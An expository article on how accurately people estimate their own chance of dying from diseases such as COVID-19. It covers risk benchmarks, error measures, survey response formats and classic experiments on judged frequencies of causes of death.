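# How accurately people estimate their chance of dying from a disease, and why the estimates differ by age

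## What counts as an accurate answer

When surveys ask people for their chance of dying from a disease, the answers often differ from the statistical figure by a factor of ten or more, and most of these large errors are overestimates. *Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020) found that in March 2020 American adults gave themselves, on average, a 14 percent chance of dying if they caught the coronavirus, more than ten times the common estimates. In *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2024), Americans aged 18 to 30 surveyed later in 2020 gave an average of 8 percent, when the figure for their age was about 0.01 percent.

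Psychologists, economists and survey researchers study perceived mortality risk, which is the probability of dying that respondents state for themselves or for people like them. Researchers compare it with a statistical estimate, called the benchmark. A claim such as "800 times too high" depends on which probability the researcher asked for, how good the benchmark is, and how the researcher measured the difference between the two.

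### Which probability the question asks for

Questions about the danger of a disease can refer to the chance of catching it, the chance of dying once infected, the chance of dying of it within some period, or the share of all deaths it causes. These figures can differ enormously for the same person and the same disease.

Suppose a woman thinks she has a 20 percent chance of catching an infection this winter, and a 1 percent chance of dying if she does. Her estimated chance of dying of it this winter is then 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent. A researcher who compared that 0.2 percent with the death rate among people already infected would make her estimate of the risk after infection look five times lower than it is.

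Ciancio and colleagues avoided this by asking separately for the chance of infection within three months and the chance of death if infected, then multiplying each person's two answers. The average answers were 20.2 and 13.8 percent, and the average of the products was 3.8 percent. Multiplying the two averages gives only 2.8 percent, because people who gave a high chance of infection also tended to give a high chance of death. The combined risk therefore has to be calculated for each person before averaging.

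The share of deaths is even easier to confuse with a personal risk. Woloshin, Schwartz and Welch (2002), in *Risk Charts*, calculated from American deaths in 1998 that about 4 in 1,000 women aged 20 who had never smoked would die within ten years, half of them from accidents. A woman in this group therefore has about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in an accident over the decade. Someone who is asked for that chance but gives the share of deaths, 50 percent, will be wrong by a factor of 250, yet may know the facts perfectly well.

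For an infectious disease, the accurate answer also depends on which group the deaths are divided by. The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die of the infection. The case fatality rate is the share of diagnosed cases who die, and it is higher when mild cases go untested. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (Levin, Hanage and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for New York City in spring 2020: 8 million residents, an estimated 1.6 million infections, 220,000 reported cases and about 17,000 deaths. Dividing the deaths by cases gives roughly 8 percent, by infections roughly 1 percent, and by residents roughly 0.2 percent.

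News reports in early 2020 mostly had data only on cases and deaths, so some respondents may have been thinking of the case fatality rate. Levin and colleagues put the ratio of the case fatality rate to the infection fatality rate at about 15 to 1 for ages 30 to 49, 7 to 1 for ages 50 to 69, and 5 to 1 for ages 70 to 79, because mild infections are more common in younger adults. If everyone correctly reported the case fatality rate for their own age, a researcher using infection fatality rates would conclude that people aged 30 to 49 exaggerate three times as much as people aged 70 to 79.

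### Where the benchmark comes from

For death from any cause, the accurate answer usually comes from a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each year of age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a one-year chance of death of 0.094 percent at age 25 and 0.28 percent at 45. The chance over a longer period can be calculated from the number of survivors. At the death rates of 2024, 98,541 of 100,000 newborns would reach 25 and 97,329 would reach 35, so a 25-year-old's chance of dying within ten years is 1 − 97,329/98,541, or 1.2 percent. The ten-year chance is 3.8 percent at 45 and 37.5 percent at 75.

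These figures come from a period table, which applies the death rates of a single year to an imaginary group for its whole life. A cohort table follows people born in a given year, and it needs a forecast for anyone still alive. The choice of table hardly matters over one year, but it matters a good deal over fifty, because a 25-year-old will face the death rates of later decades at later ages. A respondent who expects medicine to improve can therefore reasonably give an estimate that differs from the period figure.

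Calculating the chance of dying from a single cause takes one more step, which is to account for deaths from other causes, because a man who dies of cancer at 22 cannot die in an accident at 25. To find a 20-year-old man's ten-year chance of accidental death, Woloshin, Schwartz and Welch started with 100,000 such men and applied the accident rate for that age, which gave 59 deaths. They then removed everyone who had died that year of any cause, leaving 99,864, and applied the accident rate for age 21, which gave 66 more. After ten rounds the total was 535 accidental deaths, or about 0.5 percent. The causes come from death certificates, which contain errors. They probably undercount deaths from diabetes and high blood pressure, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About the Interactive Risk Charts*, a guide to American mortality estimates.

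A new infection has no such record behind it. Levin and colleagues therefore combined studies that had estimated how many people in a place had been infected, mostly from antibodies in blood samples, with counts of deaths there. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the infection fatality rate and obtained

fatality in percent = 10^(−3.27 + 0.0524 × age).

| Age | Exponent | Infection fatality rate | Deaths among the infected |
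|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1.96 | 0.01% | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 45 | −0.91 | 0.12% | about 1 in 820 |
| 75 | 0.66 | 4.6% | about 1 in 22 |

Each extra year of age adds 0.0524 to the exponent, so the risk increases tenfold about every 19 years (1/0.0524) and doubles in a little under six. A 75-year-old's risk is about 400 times that of a 25-year-old.

The formula describes wealthy countries in 2020, before vaccines, so it is a poor guide to anyone's risk today. Even for 2020, it is less certain at young ages than the curve suggests. A larger analysis, *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), gives 0.029 percent at 25, 0.29 percent at 45 and 4.8 percent at 75. The two sets of estimates are close for old people but differ by a factor of more than two at 25 and 45. The rate also varied by time and place. In the 2022 analysis, the overall American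 rate fell from 1.28 percent in April 2020 to 0.75 percent by January 2021. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) estimates 0.06 percent for ages 18 to 45 in New York City's first wave, and a gentler rise with age than the formula implies.

This uncertainty matters little when judging the largest errors in survey answers. A 25-year-old's answer of 1 percent is about 90 times too high by the formula and about 34 times too high by the later estimate. One percent is close to that person's chance of dying from any cause over the next ten years. But where a group's answers differ from the benchmark by a factor of two or three, the error could be in the benchmark.

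### Measuring the distance

The ratio error is the stated probability divided by the benchmark, so a value of 1 means a perfect answer. The point error is the stated probability minus the benchmark, in percentage points. The choice of measure can change which of two people counts as more accurate. For example, if Anna states 1 percent when the true probability is 0.01 percent, and Bernard states 3 percent when it is 5 percent, Bernard is more accurate by ratio error (0.6 versus Anna's 100), but Anna is more accurate by point error (0.99 points too high versus Bernard's 2 points too low).

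| | Stated | True | Ratio error | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | +0.99 |
| Bernard | 3% | 5% | 0.6 | −2 |

Anna's estimate is much further off than Bernard's by ratio, but his error is twice as large in percentage points. He underestimates deaths by 20 per thousand people like him, while she overestimates them by about 10 per thousand people like her. The ratio seems the better measure of whether someone grasps a risk's order of magnitude, and the point error is more useful when the stakes grow in proportion to the probability, as with the price of life insurance.

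The benchmark also limits how large an error can be on either measure. Nobody can state more than 100 percent, so Bernard could overstate his risk by a factor of 20 at most, while Anna could overstate hers by a factor of 10,000. Anna cannot understate her risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. Because the young have tiny benchmarks and the old have large ones, a careless or random answer will tend to look like a huge exaggeration from a young person and may look like an underestimate from an old one.

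Discrimination is the degree to which people at higher risk give higher estimates. Anna and Bernard do well on this measure because Bernard has the higher risk and gives the higher estimate. A population could overstate every risk tenfold and still discriminate perfectly. If everyone from 18 to 90 instead gave the average risk for the whole country, their estimates would be right on average but wouldn't discriminate at all. Accuracy on average is therefore weak evidence that people know their own risk.

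The mean and the median can give very different pictures of how accurate people are. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their work, reported that Americans' estimates of their own chance of dying if infected had a mean of 5.3 percent and a median of 1 percent, compared with a general benchmark of 0.68 percent. The mean was about eight times the benchmark, while the median was only about 50 percent too high. Both descriptions are true, and they differ because answers cannot fall below zero but can run up to 100, so a minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above the median. For example, if eight people say 0.5 percent and two say 50 percent, the mean is 10.4 percent and the median is 0.5 percent.

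True risks are lopsided too, so the median is not automatically the better summary. If three people aged 25, 45 and 75 all gave exactly the risk that the Levin formula assigns to their age, their mean answer would be 1.6 percent and their median answer 0.12 percent. A researcher who compared that median with a benchmark for the whole population would wrongly conclude that the group greatly underestimated its risk. Putting their average age, 48, into the formula doesn't help, because it gives 0.18 percent, far below their mean risk. A sound comparison uses a benchmark for each respondent, or at least for each narrow age group, and compares means with means and medians with medians.

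### Whose risk is the true one

A benchmark might take into account more than age, such as whether a person smokes. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status* (Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues, 2023) gives a 60-year-old White American man a 14.5 percent chance of dying within ten years. The figure is 9.7 percent if he has never smoked and 27.3 percent if he currently smokes. The relative differences are larger for lung cancer, where the chance of death is 1.2 percent for all such men, 0.3 percent for those who have never smoked and 3.8 percent for current smokers. A man in this group who estimates his lung cancer risk at 1.2 percent therefore matches the overall figure, but his estimate is four times the figure for men who have never smoked and about a third of the figure for smokers.

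A person belongs to many groups at once, each with its own death rate, and no rule determines which rate is that person's "true" risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Defining the group in more detail helps only while there are enough data to estimate its death rate. The National Cancer Institute's charts account for age, sex, race and smoking but leave out family history, heavy drinking and work with asbestos, any of which could justify a different answer.

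Respondents often know such things about themselves when the researcher does not. In the COVID-19 surveys of Bordalo and colleagues, people estimated deaths among 1,000 people "very similar to you", with health status among the listed similarities, whereas the Levin formula uses only age. A 40-year-old with severe lung disease who gave a high number may therefore have been more accurate than the benchmark. Bordalo and colleagues found a wide spread in people's estimates for themselves and accepted that it might partly reflect real differences in vulnerability. However, Levin and colleagues cite British data in which frailty and other illnesses added only modestly to the risk once age was known, so the allowance for health should perhaps not be large for COVID-19.

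Private knowledge is a much weaker explanation when a whole group's answers differ from the statistics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have a serious illness and a 50 percent chance of dying within ten years, and the other 900 have a 10 percent chance. If every man knows and states his own risk, the mean answer is 14 percent, which matches the group's death rate because the statistics already include the sick. So when a representative sample of young adults gives a mean hundreds of times above the benchmark, illnesses known only to them cannot explain the difference. The median is less reliable for this comparison. In this example it is 10 percent, which would look like optimism even though every man answered correctly.

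These comparisons assume that survey respondents resemble the people in the death statistics, which is doubtful for the old. Levin and colleagues note that studies that excluded nursing-home deaths found markedly lower fatality rates, and an online survey is unlikely to reach many nursing-home residents. A healthy 80-year-old living at home who gives a figure below the benchmark for her age may therefore be underestimating her risk by less than the comparison suggests, or not at all.

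## How surveys ask for a chance of dying

The answer format limits what respondents can report. Someone who believes her chance of dying from an infection is 1 in 10,000, which is close to the Levin formula's figure for a 25-year-old, can report exactly that in some surveys. In others, the smallest answer above zero is 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10. Researchers have not agreed on a method. *The narrative bias revisited*, a study of how stories affect risk perceptions, lists several in use, including bets, tasks with balls and bins, numerical estimates, rating scales and marks on a line.

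### Response formats

The table follows a belief of 1 in 10,000 through the main formats, assuming that respondents who enter a number use whole numbers.

| Response format | Closest answers | Probability the researcher records | Ratio to the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1% | 0 or 100 |
| Count out of 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0.1% | 0 or 10 |
| "1 in X" | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
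| Line with the range below 1% enlarged | first mark above 0, if the marks are fine enough | 0.01% | 1 |
| List starting at 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Rating from 1 to 9 | 1 | none | none |
| Ten beans | 0 or 1 bean | 2.5% or 10% | 250 or 1,000 |

Surveys in wealthy countries usually ask for a percentage. In March 2020 the Understanding America Study, an internet panel at the University of Southern California, asked its members to suppose that they caught the coronavirus and then asked, "what is the chance you will die from it?" Bruine de Bruin's *Age differences in COVID-19 risk perceptions and mental health* describes the response format as a visual linear scale, which is a line from 0 to 100 percent on which respondents mark a point. On a line 10 centimetres long, 1 percent is one millimetre from the zero end and 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of a millimetre from it, too close for anyone to mark.

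When respondents type a percentage instead, they can enter 0.01 if the box accepts decimals, but many will probably type 0 or 1. These rounding errors don't cancel out. If everyone in a group believes their chance of dying is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) and types either 0 or 1, the group's mean is correct only when 1 person in 100 types 1. If 10 in 100 do, the mean is ten times too high.

Surveys can also ask for a count instead of a probability. In *Older People are Less Pessimistic about the Health Risks of Covid-19*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to imagine 1,000 people "very similar to you" who catch the virus, and enter how many would die. They chose counts because the true probabilities could be very small, and because earlier psychological research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

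Counts may not be easier for everyone. In British interviews, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*) showed people designs for an online risk calculator, and 7 of 14 found counts hard to understand. Three said they would have to convert the count into a percentage, and three thought counts made the risk seem higher. The numbers were small, and these people were reading a risk that someone else had calculated rather than stating their own.

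The denominator can also be a whole country. *Influenza pandemic* describes a survey of 1,168 people, who estimated how many would die in a serious flu epidemic in a population of 4.6 million. In this format, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is 460 deaths, which is easy to write down. Of the respondents, 48 percent gave a figure below the authorities' prediction, 22 percent gave a similar one, 3 percent gave a higher one and 27 percent were uncertain. Low estimates outnumbered high ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for small percentages. The format may not be the cause, because respondents were not randomly assigned to it and the question was about the nation rather than their own risk. It could still contribute, because a thousand deaths sounds like a lot but is only about 0.02 percent of a population that size.

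A question in the form "1 in X" lets respondents report any small risk, because they supply the second number. But a larger number means a smaller risk, which is easy to mix up, and chances above one half are awkward to write this way. Researchers also have to convert the answers to probabilities before averaging them. If one person writes 100 and another writes 10,000, their mean risk is 0.505 percent, or about 1 in 198. Averaging the two written numbers gives 1 in 5,050, which is about 25 times lower.

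Another solution is to keep the line from 0 to 100 percent and enlarge its lower end. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues proposed this in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (2000), with a magnifying glass over the part between 0 and 1 percent. If the enlarged part has 100 divisions, the first mark above zero is 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that equal distances no longer stand for equal amounts of risk, which some people dislike. Freeman and colleagues showed interviewees a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the risk by the same factor, and 21 of 29 found it confusing or unfair.

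Some surveys offer a short list of percentages. Boon-Falleur, Dormont and Chevallier (2022), in *Does higher perceived risk of morbidity and mortality decrease risk-taking?*, used French data from June 2020 in which respondents rated "the probability that you die as a result of contracting COVID-19" as 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent. Even the lowest option is far above a 25-year-old's true risk, so the answers cannot show whether young people exaggerate. The list also cuts off high answers, since someone who believed their risk was 50 percent could choose no more than 25. When the researchers averaged each person's answers on infection, serious illness and death, 28 percent of people scored exactly 1 percent and 17 percent scored exactly 25 percent, which means they had picked the same extreme option all three times.

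The French survey also let people answer "I don't know". The researchers excluded everyone who chose this for any of the risk questions, which seems to have been at least 1,100 of the 5,000 respondents. In a survey without that option, many such people would presumably give a number, which would be included in the average.

Some surveys ask for a rating instead of a probability. Freeman and colleagues had 500 British adults rate their chance of catching and dying from COVID-19 from 1 ("not at all likely") to 9 ("almost certain"). Someone who believed their chance was 1 in 10,000 would presumably choose 1, but so might someone who believed it was 1 in a million or 1 in 100, so researchers can't calculate a ratio error from the answer. People who believe the same probability may also choose different verbal labels, such as "very likely" and "fairly likely".

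Ratings can still measure discrimination. Freeman and colleagues estimated each person's risk of death after infection from age and health. The rank correlation between these estimates and people's ratings was 0.4, which they considered weak; a correlation of 1 would mean that both put people in the same order. The correlation may be low partly because the estimates left out exposure, which also affects the chance of catching and dying from the disease, and because the researchers had only partial information about people's health.

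### Counting beans

Percentages are hard to use in places where many people have had little schooling. *Subjective expectations in the context of HIV/AIDS in Malawi* (Delavande and Kohler, 2009) describes an alternative used with more than 3,000 adults in rural Malawi. The interviewer gave each respondent a cup of ten beans and a plate, and explained that "One bean represents one chance out of 10". No beans on the plate meant the event was certain not to happen, five meant it was as likely as not, and ten meant it was certain to happen.

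Respondents practised by estimating their chance of beating the interviewer at Bawo, a local board game, and the chance that a newborn baby would die within a year. They then gave the chance that they would go to market within two days and within two weeks. The chance for two weeks cannot be smaller than the chance for two days, and only 0.6 percent of respondents gave a smaller one. To show their own chance of dying, they put down beans for one year, then added more for five years and again for ten.

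Respondents could not accurately show a belief of 1 in 10,000 with ten beans. In the script, zero beans meant that the respondent was sure an event would not happen, and one or two beans meant that it was unlikely "but it is still possible". A respondent who listened carefully and thought death very unlikely but possible might therefore put down one bean, or 10 percent. Delavande and Kohler assumed that people rounded to the nearest bean, so they took zero beans to mean any chance below 5 percent and counted it as 2.5 percent when calculating averages.

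This coarseness explains little of the high average in Malawi. The mean stated chance of dying within a year was 20 percent. Of the respondents, 29 percent put down no beans and 24 percent put down one. If all of them had believed their risk was practically zero, the mean would still have been about 17 percent, because most of it came from people who put down two or more beans.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the rounding to keep the method simple. An Indian survey described in *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* used ten beans to reduce respondents' mental effort, which meant they had to round to the nearest 10 percent. Twenty beans let respondents answer in steps of 5 percent, but one step is still 500 times as large as a risk of 1 in 10,000.

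### Experiments comparing formats

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tested how the response format affects answers by randomly assigning formats in an online survey of a nationally representative Dutch sample. Respondents estimated their chances of dying, getting the flu and experiencing other health events. One group typed a number from 0 to 100 percent, another marked a visual linear scale, and a third used a version of that scale with a magnifier that appeared after a click.

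Both visual scales produced fewer focal answers of 0, 50 and 100 percent than the typed format did, especially among people with weak number skills. Respondents liked the plain line best. Answers in all three formats correlated with health behaviour and outcomes, and the correlations seemed slightly better for the visual scales. The correlations show that the answers help identify who is at greater risk, but not which format gives answers closest to the true probability. Answers could correlate well with outcomes even if people overstated every small risk.

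Maffioli and Mohanan (2018), in *Touching beliefs*, compared twenty beans with a slider on a touchscreen in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. They randomly assigned 150 people to each. The slider moved in steps of 1 percent, and pictures at its two ends grew and shrank with the probability. The answers were almost the same:

| Question | Measure | Beans | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive in 20 years | Mean | 73.5% | 74.5% |
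| Chance of being alive in 20 years | Median | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of having diabetes | Mean | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Chance of having diabetes | Median | 0% | 0% |

Respondents rated the slider easier, at 2.3 against 3.4 on a ten-point scale of difficulty. It also reduced answers of 50 percent to the diabetes question, though not clearly to the survival question. The result is reassuring for large probabilities but provides little evidence about tiny ones. Maffioli and Mohanan chose the sample size to detect a difference in means of about 7 percentage points, and a survey of young adults could be wrong by a factor of several hundred while being off by fewer points than that.

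Other comparisons use two answers from the same people. In *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, Dutch adults aged 18 to 65 gave the age to which they expected to live and their chances of surviving to various ages. The age at which their stated chance of survival fell to 50 percent was, on average, about 3.5 years higher than the age they expected to reach. The same person can therefore seem more or less optimistic depending on which answer a researcher analyses.

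### The questionnaire of May 2020

Before reaching the question about death, respondents in the survey by Bordalo and colleagues gave their age, sex, race, income and region, and then had to promise thoughtful and careful answers. Anyone who declined, or who said they couldn't promise, could not continue.

Respondents then answered two practice questions. In the first, they read that about 20 in 1,000 Americans live in Massachusetts and had to work out how many that would be in 5,000. Only those who answered 100 could go on. In the second, they guessed how many people in the United States have red hair, first per 1,000 and then per 10,000, and the second number had to be ten times the first. The survey then expressed their guess as a percentage and with other denominators, and gave the true figure of about 15 in 1,000.

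Respondents next estimated how many of 1,000 people very similar to themselves would catch COVID-19 in the following nine weeks. The next screen restated the answer, for example as "300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent", and let them change it. Respondents then estimated how many of 1,000 infected people like themselves would need hospital treatment and how many would die. The survey did not restate these answers or invite respondents to revise them, so the question about dying, which had the smallest true probabilities for young adults, had less checking than the question about infection.

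The checks probably removed some people who misunderstood the format or weren't paying attention. They also removed people who were bad at arithmetic, so errors could be larger in the general public than in this sample. The analysis used the remaining 1,522 respondents. Qualtrics, the company that recruited them, did not tell the researchers how many people had failed the checks.

The practice questions may have affected the answers too. Respondents saw two figures in them, 20 and 15 per 1,000, shortly before estimating deaths, and their median estimate for people like themselves was between 10 and 20 per 1,000. Bordalo and colleagues gave everyone the same examples, so this may be a coincidence. But respondents who guessed higher for red hair also guessed higher for death, by about 11 deaths per 1,000 for every extra 100 redheads per 1,000, with other characteristics held constant. Some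 respondents seem to give large numbers whatever the subject.

### An experiment on question order

Bordalo and colleagues also randomized the order of the questions. One group first answered about people like themselves. The other three first estimated COVID-19 deaths per 1,000 infected people by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

| Question asked first | Increase in stated own risk of death, per 1,000 | Standard error |
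|---|---|---|
| Deaths by age | 30.5 | 7.7 |
| Deaths by gender | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| Deaths by race | 23.6 | 7.7 |

The figures come from a regression that controls for respondents' other characteristics, and the gender effect is only weakly significant. They are effects on the mean, which a few very high answers can change a lot. But they are still large. An increase of 30.5 per 1,000, or about 3 percentage points, is nearly 300 times the risk that the Levin formula gives for a 25-year-old.

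Bordalo and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether thinking about age, gender or race changes how people see their own risk. A simpler explanation for the higher answers is that all three groups had just typed several estimates of deaths per 1,000, which may have served as high starting points because respondents generally gave higher figures for others than for people like themselves. If thinking about these categories were the whole explanation, beginning with age should have lowered the answers of the young and raised those of the old, and there is no obvious reason why beginning with race would raise the average. The stated risk of hospital treatment also increased in all three groups, by 43 to 53 per 1,000, while the stated risk of infection showed no clear change. However, only the infection question let people revise their answer, which may have kept those answers steadier.

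### Living and dying

People's estimates depend on whether a researcher asks for their chance of living to 75 or of dying by 75, although the two chances must add up to 100 percent. In *Life expectancy as a constructed belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned people to give their chances of living to certain ages or of dying by them. Answers to the "live to" wording implied life expectancies about seven to nine years longer, probably because people asked about living think first of reasons why they might live.

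The slider used in India partly addressed this problem by showing both outcomes at once. At 75 percent, the picture of the event happening was three times as large as the picture of it not happening. Most surveys present only one outcome. Questions about COVID-19 usually ask about dying, while studies of ageing tend to ask about living, so the wording could partly explain why people are pessimistic in the former and optimistic in the latter.

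The answer also depends on the period the question covers. The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing asks "What are the chances you will live to be age x or more?" and shows a card with a scale from 0 to 100. According to *Biopsychosocial predictors of perceived life expectancy in a national sample*, the target age is 75 for people up to 65, 80 for those aged 66 to 69, and 85 for those aged 70 to 74. A 65-year-old is therefore asked about the next 10 years and a 66-year-old about the next 14. The 66-year-old should give a noticeably lower answer even if both have the same view of their health, so a graph of the raw answers by age would show a drop caused by the change in target age.

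### "You" and "people like you"

The Understanding America Study asked for the chance that "you" will die, whereas Bordalo and colleagues asked about people very similar to the respondent in age, gender, race, social and economic position, neighbourhood and health. An answer given as a count, such as 20 deaths in 1,000, has to refer to a group. Asking about a group also makes the answer more like a death rate, which is what the benchmark measures. However, respondents have to decide who is similar to them. A woman with asthma may picture 1,000 women with asthma, or 1,000 women of her age.

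Answers can change considerably when a survey asks about someone other than the respondent. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, report that in surveys between 2006 and 2018, Malawians aged 45 and over put their own chance of surviving five years at 46 to 58 percent on average. In a 2017 survey, the average for a hypothetical healthy person was 70 percent. Some of the difference is reasonable, since not every respondent was healthy. But a researcher would reach quite different conclusions about how pessimistic these people were depending on which question the survey asked.

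To answer a question about death after infection, respondents must suppose they have caught the disease, but the wording does not always make this clear. In English translation, the French question about dying "as a result of contracting COVID-19" could mean either the chance of dying once infected or the chance of both catching the disease and dying of it.

Bordalo and colleagues explicitly asked about the chance of dying if infected, but they counted only infections and deaths within the next nine weeks. This leaves out many deaths among people infected near the end of that period, so a respondent who took the question literally would give a figure below the infection fatality rate. Few people probably read it that strictly.

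### Paying for accuracy

Economists often pay people for accurate predictions, on the theory that money makes them think harder and answer honestly. A common method starts with a prize and deducts a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the person's true belief is q, the expected penalty is

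q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the answer, so respondents do best by stating p = q. For small probabilities, though, the financial incentive to be accurate almost disappears. With a prize of $100 and a belief of 1 in 10,000, stating 1 percent, which is 100 times too high, costs the respondent an expected 100 × (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about one cent.

Researchers can hardly pay respondents based on whether the respondents die. They could pay for answers close to a published death rate, but that requires a trusted figure. Bordalo and colleagues decided against paying for accuracy because the data on COVID-19 were so uncertain. Such payments would also encourage online respondents to look up the figure.

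### Two kinds of panel

The Understanding America Study is a probability-based panel. It recruits people from randomly selected addresses and lends internet-connected tablets to those who need them to take part. In March 2020, 6,666 of the 8,489 members invited answered the questions on COVID-19. Bruine de Bruin then weighted the answers to give more influence to people from groups that were underrepresented in the sample.

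Bordalo and colleagues used an opt-in sample of people who had volunteered for paid surveys. Qualtrics filled quotas for gender, age, income, region and race, turning people away once a group was full. Quotas make a sample resemble the population in the chosen characteristics but don't control the others. Education had no quota, and 56 percent of the respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 34 percent with a college degree in Bruine de Bruin's weighted sample. This could affect the average, because people's estimates of their own risk were about 5 deaths per 1,000 higher with each step up in education.

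Survey research cited by Bruine de Bruin finds that panels recruited by address tend to represent the population better than opt-in panels and to produce better data, partly because opt-in panels attract more careless or bogus answers. Even with random recruitment, Bruine de Bruin notes, ill and vulnerable people, who have the highest risk of death, may have been less likely to respond. The two American surveys used different questions as well as different panels. One asked for a percentage about "you" and the other for a count of people like you, so a difference between their results could come from the recruitment, the response format or the wording.

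## Estimates for familiar causes of death and diseases

Much of the research on how well people know the dangers of familiar diseases goes back to experiments by psychologists in Oregon in the 1970s. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) chose 41 causes of death, from vitamin poisoning, which killed about one American a year, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000, and the total for all diseases. They took the actual death tolls from national statistics for 1968 to 1973, which were much more reliable than any available for COVID-19 in 2020.

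### Which cause kills more people?

The participants in the first experiment were 111 people who answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student newspaper and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the researchers regarded as representative of the best-informed people in town. Everyone saw the same 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they imagined a randomly chosen person living in the United States, chose the cause more likely to kill that person in the next year, and wrote down how many times more likely it was.

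The students chose correctly 71 percent of the time and the League members 77 percent, when guessing would have given 50. Most people were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but 63 percent of the students chose botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, over lightning, which killed 52 times as many people. Most students were also wrong about strokes, which killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents combined. Only 20 percent of them chose stroke.

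The numerical answers were much worse. Lichtenstein and colleagues averaged them using the geometric mean, in which an answer ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. On average, the students thought road accidents killed 356 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. They underestimated the ratio of deaths from strokes to deaths from botulism, giving an average answer of 106 when the true ratio was 102,000. The typical student was off by a factor of about 22, and the typical League member by about 18.

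Reluctance to write very large numbers probably isn't the main reason for the errors about death. The researchers gave other students the same task with pairs of English words, asking which was more common in print, and with pairs of occupations. Both sets of answers were considerably closer to the truth, and the students who compared words didn't underestimate even the largest ratios.

### How many people die of it each year?

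Comparing two causes of death cannot show which one a person has misjudged. In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many Americans died each year from each cause on the list. The researchers gave each student the true toll for one cause, rounded, as a guide. They told 40 students that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. They left out four students whose answers were extremely high or low.

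The table shows some of the answers from the group that knew the toll of road accidents. The third column gives the estimate one would expect from each cause's toll, based on a curve that Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted to the estimates for all the causes.

| Cause | True deaths a year | Estimate expected from the curve | Actual mean estimate | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | about 190 | 379 | 190 |
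| Tornado | 90 | about 380 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Lightning | 107 | about 400 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | about 4,000 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | about 4,400 | 3,009 | 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | about 6,300 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | about 20,000 | 10,668 | 0.05 |

The curve is much too flat. Strokes killed about 100,000 times as many people as botulism, but the curve is only about 100 times as high for strokes. Students therefore tended to overestimate small death tolls and underestimate large ones, a pattern called compression.

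The death toll at which students' estimates generally changed from too high to too low depended on the figure the researchers had given them. It was about 800 deaths a year for the group told that road accidents killed 50,000 people, and about 250 for the group told the figure for electrocution. The road accident group also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. A single number in the instructions can therefore change whether people appear to overestimate deaths from a particular disease.

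The students also gave very different estimates for causes with similar death tolls. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the students' estimate for tornadoes was five times as high. Homicide and emphysema, a lung disease, also had similar tolls, but the students estimated almost three times as many deaths from homicide. These errors were systematic, because the two groups' estimates deviated from their respective curves in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.91 across the causes.

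It is important to distinguish the flattening from the cause-specific error because they can work in opposite directions, as they did for homicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues list homicide among the most overestimated causes because the estimate was about twice what the curve predicts, but students still underestimated the true toll by more than half. For diabetes, both errors lowered the estimate. The flattening alone would have reduced an accurate estimate of 38,950 deaths to about 6,300, and the students' average was a third of that.

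### Where the errors about particular causes come from

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge how common a cause of death is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. News reports could make some causes much easier to recall than others, so the researchers counted the deaths reported in the local daily newspaper on 184 days in 1975. The newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more Americans. It reported none from diabetes. Among the measures the researchers tried, the number of reported deaths was the best single predictor of how far people's estimates of yearly deaths differed from the curve.

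Respondents could also have confused how many people a disease kills with how often it kills those who have it. Most people who know someone with asthma know someone who is living with it, so they might think asthma rarely causes death. Another 31 students rated how likely each condition was to kill someone who had it, but these ratings did not correlate with the errors in the estimates of yearly deaths.

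The students' age could also have affected their estimates, since they had probably known few people who died of a stroke or diabetes and may have known several who died in road accidents. A later reanalysis compared the estimates with deaths in the students' own age group.

Explaining the likely causes of error did not help people correct wrong estimates. The researchers showed 56 people a set of badly wrong answers from the earlier experiment and asked for better ones. About half also read a warning that news coverage, vivid events and personal experience may distort estimates. On average, 54 percent of those who read the warning gave answers closer to the truth, compared with 52 percent of those who did not.

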